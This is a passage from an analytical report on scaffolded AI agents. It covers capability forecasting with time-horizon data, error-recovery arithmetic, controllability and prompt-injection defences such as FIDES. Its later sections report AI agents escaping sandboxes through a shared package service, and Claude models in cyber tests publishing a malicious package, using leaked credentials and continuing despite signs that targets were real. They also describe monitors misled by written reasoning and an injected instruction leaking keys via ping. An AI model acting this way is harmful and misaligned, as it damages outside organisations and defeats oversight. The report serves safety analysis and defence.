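Fan and Lan asked how far older mechanisms have returned in working form. Their review covers work up to 26 July 2026 and compares ten families of historical architecture with eight general runtimes, the frameworks on which developers build agents, and the 42 specialized systems. They rate how fully a modern system implements a mechanism on a scale from D0 to D4. For an intention, the levels would be roughly:

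- D0: the designers describe the agent as having goals.
- D1: the software has a function for setting a goal.
- D2: it stores the intention explicitly.
- D3: the stored intention controls behaviour, for example by blocking an action that departs from it.
- D4: experience changes how the agent makes or revises such commitments.

A separate scale records whether the designers borrowed the mechanism or developed a similar one independently, because many of the resemblances are not evidence that anyone learned from the older systems.

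Nine of the ten families reached D3 or D4 in at least one modern system. Fan and Lan conclude that researchers have rebuilt individual mechanisms much more often than the couplings between them. For example, some BDI hybrids have explicit intentions, and other systems revise plans or change their methods. But no system in the review combines a lasting intention with general rules for reconsidering it and the authority to change method during a task without changing the goal.

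Integration problems may have returned for three reasons. Different developers build an agent's parts, and no part has authority over the others. A plan stored in natural language has no fixed meaning, because the next model call has to interpret it. And researchers can more easily demonstrate an improvement in one component than in how components work together.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. Fan and Lan kept a coupling on their list of gaps only if no system they reviewed had it, and a combination of several features is bound to be rarer than any one of them. One person did the coding, and each rating describes the most advanced example found, not how common the mechanism is. Hearsay-II's low rating, D2, is based on two general frameworks and omits recent blackboard systems in which a model chooses which agent acts next. The review also does not compare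 performance, so it gives no evidence that restoring the missing couplings would improve agents.

### What language models changed

Developers no longer have to write broad knowledge by hand, as TacAir-Soar's developers did. They can also connect components through natural language. A paragraph describing a calendar tool may be enough for a model to use it, whereas CALO's designers had to fit each component into a shared ontology.

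Agents that exchange messages in prose can interpret them differently. If one agent tells another to "finish the report by Friday", the second may aim for Thursday night or Friday evening. A form with fields for the date and time would expose the missing detail. Designers can use strict formats for dates, amounts and permissions and leave the rest in prose. Like CALO's designers, they still have to choose what to make precise, but for far fewer items.

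### Cyc and OpenCog

The comparison so far favours systems that worked well enough for someone to test and describe them. Cyc and OpenCog, which are not among Fan and Lan's ten families, help correct for this. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down in formal logic. It grew to millions of statements and found some commercial uses, but did not become the general reasoner he had hoped for. Its developers also had to divide its knowledge into "microtheories", because statements true in one context could contradict those in another. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog in 2008. It connected logical reasoning, program learning and control of attention through one shared store, the AtomSpace, so that each method could help when another got stuck. OpenCog became a research platform, but no well-known result, like those from RADAR's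 trials, shows how much combining the methods added.

Cyc's history is a reason to discount old failures that came from entering knowledge by hand, while OpenCog's is a reason not to assume that a shared representation will make separate methods work well together. Neither project had a fixed target like the one Harpy met in 1976, so it is hard to tell which part of either design held it back. The seven problems in the table come from the older systems, so the table leaves out difficulties with no clear precedent there, such as one agent learning to cheat by reading another's code.

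## What the record implies for capability forecasts

Old integration problems have returned in current agents, but that alone is a poor reason to expect slow progress. The history supports three arguments about forecasting, which lead to different conclusions. The first is about how much a model can already do, the second about how useful it will be, and the third about which trends a forecaster can safely extend.

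### Weak scaffolds can hide ability

1. An agent's results depend on its scaffold as well as its model.
2. Evaluators often test a model in a scaffold that suits it less well than the ones developers will build later.
3. A better scaffold can raise the results without any change to the model's weights.

Tests with weak scaffolds therefore underestimate what people will soon get from the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with settings that kept its earlier reasoning and allowed compaction. When GPT-5 was new, OpenAI also warned scientists that its performance could depend on the scaffold and on whether it had first worked through warm-up problems.

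The best objection is that the second premise is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators try a new model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a suitable scaffold before the main test. The scaffold experiments on repair tasks suggest that little ability then remains hidden, unless the evaluator has connected the model badly.

### Good parts can make a poor assistant

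1. To be useful, an agent has to fit in with files, people and rules that its builders don't control.
2. Getting parts to work together in those conditions takes much longer than getting each one to pass its own test.
3. Component scores and tidy benchmarks leave most of that work out.

By this argument, scores overestimate how useful a system will be when it arrives. CALO's evaluators learned that an assistant must be much sturdier in a real office than in a laboratory. Coding agents show a similar gap. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

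However, integration isn't always slow. Harpy met ARPA's speech target on time. Component scores can also understate usefulness, as they did for RADAR's email classifier. Even a long delay need not mean slower growth. Suppose the length of task that agents can do on a benchmark doubles every four months, and practical use trails a year behind. In practice, agents can then do tasks only an eighth as long as on the benchmark, but that length also doubles every four months.

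### Learning absorbs hand-built structure

1. Researchers have repeatedly replaced structure that people built by hand with general methods that learn from data.
2. As models learn to do what a scaffold used to do for them, the scaffold contributes less.
3. A trend measured with one scaffold combines the model's improvement with a contribution that won't stay the same.

Extending such a trend can therefore mislead forecasters. They may count the same skill twice if they add last year's gain from forced planning to next year's gain from a better model.

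Speech recognition is the clearest precedent. In 2018, the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that language systems worked much better when people put in "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" (quoted in a book extract in Fortune, 2026). The systems learned it from text instead.

A recent measurement suggests that models are also starting to do internally the reasoning they used to write out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without letting it write out its reasoning. The model would probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

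Training can't supply everything a scaffold does, such as today's test results or the user's permissions. Elaborate scaffolds also still helped some strong models write whole programs. Forecasters can expect scaffolds to help less with reasoning as models improve, but they shouldn't assume that scaffolds will stop helping altogether.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. With 100 steps and 99 per cent accuracy, it is

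0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

Now suppose that the agent, or a check outside it, catches a share *c* of the errors and the agent retries each of those steps once. A step then succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*.

If the check catches 90 per cent of errors, this comes to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989, and the whole task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The table gives other combinations.

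| Step accuracy | Errors caught and retried once | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99.5% | None | 61% |
| 95% | 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

On long tasks, recovering from errors matters more than raw step accuracy. An agent that catches most of its errors does better than one that catches none, even if it makes five times as many. To reach 90 per cent success without recovery, the more accurate agent would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. With recovery, over 90 per cent of the remaining errors are ones that the check missed, so a better check helps far more than a second retry.

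The formula leaves out some limits on recovery. An agent can retry a failed edit, but it can't take back a payment or an email. A check may also raise false alarms, causing the agent to try to fix work that was already correct.

The assumption of independent steps is doubtful because all the steps use the same model and much of the same context. A condition lost at the start can therefore spoil everything that follows. An agent that misread the request may also misread it when checking its own work, so a 90 per cent catch rate is optimistic unless the check comes from outside the agent.

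Tasks also differ. An agent might never err on nine-tenths of its tasks and have a step accuracy of only 90 per cent on the rest. Its average step accuracy would be 99 per cent, the same as before, but it would complete about 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent. Average step accuracy is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how often an agent will complete whole tasks.

METR's data show this unevenness. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88 per cent of tasks. With METR's pattern, and the same 50 per cent chance applied only to the mixed third, the figure is about 63 per cent, because repeated attempts don't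 help on tasks the agent always fails.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and runs each agent six times per task. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people took, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works. A horizon of 40 hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 40 hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

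METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Before 2026, it doubled about every seven months. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 400 hours after a year at the newer rate, compared with about 130 at the older one.

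The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and about 38 hours on the different set used in *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

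Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the flat range below that doesn't explain away the recent growth.

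The more serious limitation is that most of the tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire could do, since its human testers, like the agents, start without knowing the project. The November update added work that depends on judgment, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

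Agents may show this gap partly because some errors are easier to recover from than others. A coding agent can run the tests, find its error and try again, but it has no comparable way to check whether an evaluation it designed is pointless. Training agents to design evaluations is also harder, because developers can't automatically reward the good attempts.

### Inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

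Two AI companies have published figures on how agents perform in the companies' own research, which is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

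These numbers are another reason to doubt that errors are independent. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long. If errors occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length would square the chance of success, and 46 per cent would fall to 21. It fell only to 35, probably because agents are good at some kinds of task at any length and very poor at others. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, so an average across all tasks would be a bad guide to either.

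OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise in success since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of them, success would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. But if they delegated harder work as the agents improved, the figures would understate the progress.

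Google DeepMind's figures look worse but measure something different. AI wrote 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code counted as autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, a person set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. A change that needed three short remarks and one that needed a complete rewrite both count as human-assisted, so the 88.1 per cent measures how often people were involved but gives little indication of how much work they did.

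In the same October report, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, by which he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could be doing a lot of that work without raising the overall rate of progress if something else, such as computing power, limits it. Kavukcuoglu's claim, made in an interview, is also weaker evidence than the October measurement.

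Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He used benchmark results to estimate the length of task that each company's models should complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length in Google's, and he found that the gap was growing.

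A gap of that size supports the argument that good scores can go with limited usefulness. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months, and if the gap is widening, practical use is also growing more slowly than the scores. But some of the gap comes from how the companies count. An agent that needs one useful hint fails OpenAI's test, and Naam himself discusses the possibility that some delegated tasks were impossible. Users also value the agents highly. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents.

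### How recent forecasts turned out

A forecaster who had inferred slow progress from CALO or Cyc would have done badly over the past two years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

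Todd's own forecasts were too low. He had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a year-end time horizon of about 24 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

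Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted AI taking over research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Even so, events were closer to the scenario than many readers in 2025 would have guessed.

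Todd's results are strong evidence against inferring, as a general rule, that progress will be slow because past integration efforts failed. Many of those efforts failed because people had to enter knowledge by hand, and language models removed much of that work. The results cover revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Customers were evidently finding uses for systems that were still imperfectly integrated.

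But this is a single 18-month period, and the same events surprised all the forecasters, so their errors are not independent evidence that the next forecasts will also be too low. Revenue also doesn't measure how much checking customers have to do.

Progress may even be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI figures showing that its models' error in predicting text, measured before further training, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. All of the text came from OpenAI's own code, so the acceleration may not carry over to other subjects. METR separately estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought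 AI had probably caused much of this but had no decisive evidence.

AI capabilities can improve quickly while their effects on the world come more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and METR's update supports this view.

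Their view explains the old office assistants fairly well, since each new office needed its own connections and habits. It is less convincing for AI research, where it will probably fail first if it fails at all. A laboratory that builds agents can reorganize around them without waiting for customers or regulators, and its researchers already use them heavily. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

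### What a forecast should state

The forecast "AI will do month-long software projects by 2028" could be true or false depending on details it leaves out. A forecast must specify at least five of those details for someone to score it later.

- **Model.** A public model and a company's best internal one may be months apart.
- **Scaffold.** The forecast should name a scaffold or allow the best one available at the time. A fixed scaffold makes it easier to compare models, while the best available one is closer to what users will get.
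- **Budget.** In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A result at the higher figure may be out of reach for most users.
- **Human help.** OpenAI counted tasks with no intervention, while Google DeepMind allowed up to two rounds of instruction. The same agent would score differently under the two rules.
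- **Reliability.** If errors struck at a constant rate, an agent that completed half of all 40-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of 13-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. For work such as paying invoices, an employer would most want the 99 per cent figure.

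A better version of the forecast might be that the best public model, in any scaffold, will complete 80 per cent of a named set of month-long software projects by December 2028, with $1,000 of computing per task and no human help after the first request. The forecast should also specify who judges the results, since maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed an automatic test.

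## Keeping composite systems controllable

An agent is controllable if people can see what it is doing, limit what it can do, correct its goals and stop it. In a scaffolded agent, different parts supply these four abilities. The example in the table is an assistant that pays a company's invoices.

| Ability | What supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| See | The scaffold's record of messages and tool calls | An accountant finds the email that led to a payment |
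| Limit | Permission rules and the sandbox | The scaffold refuses any payment above $500 |
| Correct | The scaffold, which passes on a new instruction, and the model, which has to follow it | A manager tells the assistant to stop paying bills early |
| Stop | A program outside the agent | The operator ends the session and cancels the assistant's access to the bank |

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. For example, an operator who reads a complete record the next morning is too late to stop a bad payment. Correction depends most on the model, because a scaffold can put a new goal in the prompt but cannot make the model pursue it. Stopping should depend least on the model, so a disable command like Remote Agent's belongs outside the model.

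### The case for separate parts

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program from an unknown source. A program called a reference monitor checks every action the model requests against a written policy and blocks any that the policy forbids.

A single model that did everything internally would give people few places to intervene, whereas they can read a scaffolded agent's plan before it acts. In the plan-then-execute agents that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies, a planner fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted material, and a monitor then checks each call. Designers can also grant permissions separately, so that an invoice assistant can read email but not send it. Because the security policy doesn't depend on how the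 model behaves, a developer can replace the model without changing the policy.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that an operator can explain each refusal by pointing to a rule, and that tightening a policy never allows something it already blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that earlier refusals will hold.

This argument covers only what an agent does through its tools. A policy can't stop the model from giving a manager bad advice, and the paper excludes deception inside the model. Someone also has to write the policy, and a ban on sharing "sensitive" data is hard to enforce because what counts as sensitive depends on context.

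### Objections to the case

A readable plan is useful only if it reflects what drives the agent's actions. A model's written reasoning is generated text, and Anthropic warns that it does not always include all of the model's thinking. These omissions make it harder to see what an agent is doing, but they weaken permission controls less, because a monitor can block a payment without considering the model's reasons.

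Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that agents may combine harmless operations into an unsafe sequence. For example, reading a customer's file and opening a web page are both ordinary actions, but if the agent puts the customer's details into the page's address, it sends them to whoever runs the site.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from its internal tests and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but the sandboxes shared a service for fetching software packages. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet through shared infrastructure. They used the package service to communicate between sandboxes and to send requests to outside computers. They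 also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to check every route, not as proof that containment cannot work. That is fair, but checking every route is demanding because designers have to think of every service an agent can reach indirectly. Model checking, which found Remote Agent's deadlock, could reveal such a route only if engineers had included the shared service in their model.

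Training can also move functions out of the scaffold and into the model's weights, where developers can't edit them directly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests training its agent's security instructions into the model to shorten the prompt. Little would be lost in this design, because ordinary code outside the model still checks the agent's actions. Losing the ability to edit functions directly is a much bigger problem if a model also takes over the checking, because nobody can then prove which actions it will allow.

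### Instructions and data in one stream

Soar and ACT-R separate their control rules from the data those rules work on. A sentence in working memory may satisfy a rule's conditions, but it does not become a rule just by being there. If no rule makes the agent act on orders in emails, such an order has no effect. ACT-R's radar model followed stored instructions only because it had rules for doing so.

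A language model has no such boundary, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The scaffold can put markers around the web page's text, but the markers are also tokens, and how closely the model follows them depends on its training.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction into something the agent will read, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails to send to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

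*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection to attacks on ordinary computers, which store code and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as code. Part of the remedy was to let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. The paper proves that current models cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly unless something enforces a similar separation between instructions and data.

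The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. But in a study that Kolluri and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted their methods to the defences got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. Cruder attacks would probably succeed less often.

A rule that the agent must never follow instructions it finds in data would be too strict, because an agent reading the manual for an unfamiliar tool has to do some of what the manual says.

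### How FIDES restores the separation

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, enforces the separation in the scaffold. FIDES and a similar system called CaMeL both use an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but does not normally read untrusted text, which is instead read by a second, quarantined model that cannot call tools.

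FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to put any meeting in the calendar:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The scaffold stores the text of the emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether the emails contain a meeting request.
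3. The planner reads the answer, which is yes.
4. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

Before any action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels. If the planner has read untrusted text, the code blocks the action.

Strictly speaking, the planner has done so in step 3, because an attacker could influence the answer. Costa and colleagues would allow this under a looser policy, since a single yes-or-no answer can hardly contain an instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine these exceptions. If a plan depended on ten such answers, an attacker who controlled them could choose among up to 1,024 courses of action.

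Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without the yes-or-no feature on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent with no protection. None succeeded against FIDES with its label checks on, but 21 succeeded with the checks off, because the planner could still open a variable and read the attacker's text.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against the protected version, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the transcripts. In some of the attacks they discounted across the experiment, the policy had permitted the action, so "none" means that no attack broke the policy they chose.

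The protection was expensive in usefulness. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four types fell from 84 per cent without checks to 50 per cent with FIDES, and to 42 per cent when the same checks were added to the basic agent. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel because the policy let the agent use many travel tools even after reading untrusted text, so hiding the text only made the work harder.

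Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair because the unprotected agent looks good only if one ignores the supervision it would need in practice. They therefore let every agent ask a person for approval and counted the requests. The unprotected agent had to ask before every action with consequences. The team also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows which actions the policy restricts.

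With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 80.0 per cent of tasks and the basic agent 72.3 per cent. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 72.7 per cent and the basic agent 35.1 per cent. Prudentia needed an average of 7.3 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, compared with 52.0 for the basic agent.

The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did, and it cost about four to ten times as much to run as a basic agent with the same checks. Still, the GPT-5 result suggests stronger models may recover much of the usefulness lost with FIDES.

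These designs assume that the user, the tools and the labels are trustworthy. They also don't stop a false statement in an email from ending up in a summary. If the agent saves that summary to memory, the scaffold has to save the "untrusted" label with it, or the corrupted memory will look reliable when the agent retrieves it later.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment covers four incidents involving four models and seven runs. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

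Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to human error, specifically a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Carefully checking every network route beforehand or monitoring the logs live could have exposed the problem sooner. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models could attack. Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

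In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The September assessment withdrew that judgement for relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

This was clearest with Claude Mythos 5. It published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only 1 per cent of its steps.

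Anthropic then replayed the point where the model committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as often as before. Adding an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. The misconfiguration therefore explains how the model reached real systems, but not why it continued when the evidence changed. The exact percentages are uncertain because the replays used edited transcripts and other models as graders.

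Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In replays, a notice forbidding access reduced how often the model acted against the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

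An internal research model stopped on its own after recognizing a real company's name, and in July Anthropic counted this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. The model tried to quit seven more times, but it also went on to break into an outside organization's machine. Anthropic's experiments with the internal research model suggest that a working exit would have helped. That model had also lost its target, and when its instructions let it quit without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering the loss.

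Isolating the tests would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions online.

Reminding Mythos 5 of its limits lost much of its effect within a few turns, whereas a network block would not weaken in this way. In replays near the harmful actions, a message restating which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

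Training can correct some of this behaviour. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It released a version trained without those tasks, which its employees found much more usable, but now considers that release a mistake. In simulated repeats of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

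### Where safeguards fail

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. This is harder for an agent than for a phone app, which does much the same job every day, so its developer can list what it needs. An agent's needs change with every request, and its designer can easily misjudge a permission. For example, Claude Code used to require approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys through `ping`.

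At an approval point, a person must approve the action a model requests before it is carried out. Too many approval points cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Prudentia can reduce the number by asking the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, one approval replaces ten, but the user also vouches for any instruction an attacker has hidden in the email. An approval system also needs a rule for when the user doesn't reply. Electric Elves went ahead if the user didn't reply within a time limit, but for a payment or a deletion the safer default is to do nothing.

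Anthropic also ran the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on transcripts of the first three incidents. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, and only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like a normal exercise.

Audit records help only if somebody examines them. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, so Anthropic widened the search to 481 million and had Claude review 9.2 million of those. By July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

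Written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed. However, the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. Auditors should therefore review actions both with and without the model's explanation.

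Rollback works well for files but poorly for anything that has left the machine. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Ding and colleagues want every outside effect to remain traceable to the stored information that authorized it. Rollback can also create new problems, since restoring last week's settings might bring back a permission that the user cancelled yesterday. For actions nobody can undo, Jin and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation first and refusing to act if a check fails.

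Stopping an agent has the same limitation. Ending the program does not recall an email or withdraw a published package, and other agents may keep copying a cheat that the agent left in a shared record. The operator also has to revoke the agent's passwords and cancel its scheduled jobs, then use the audit record to find what else it changed.
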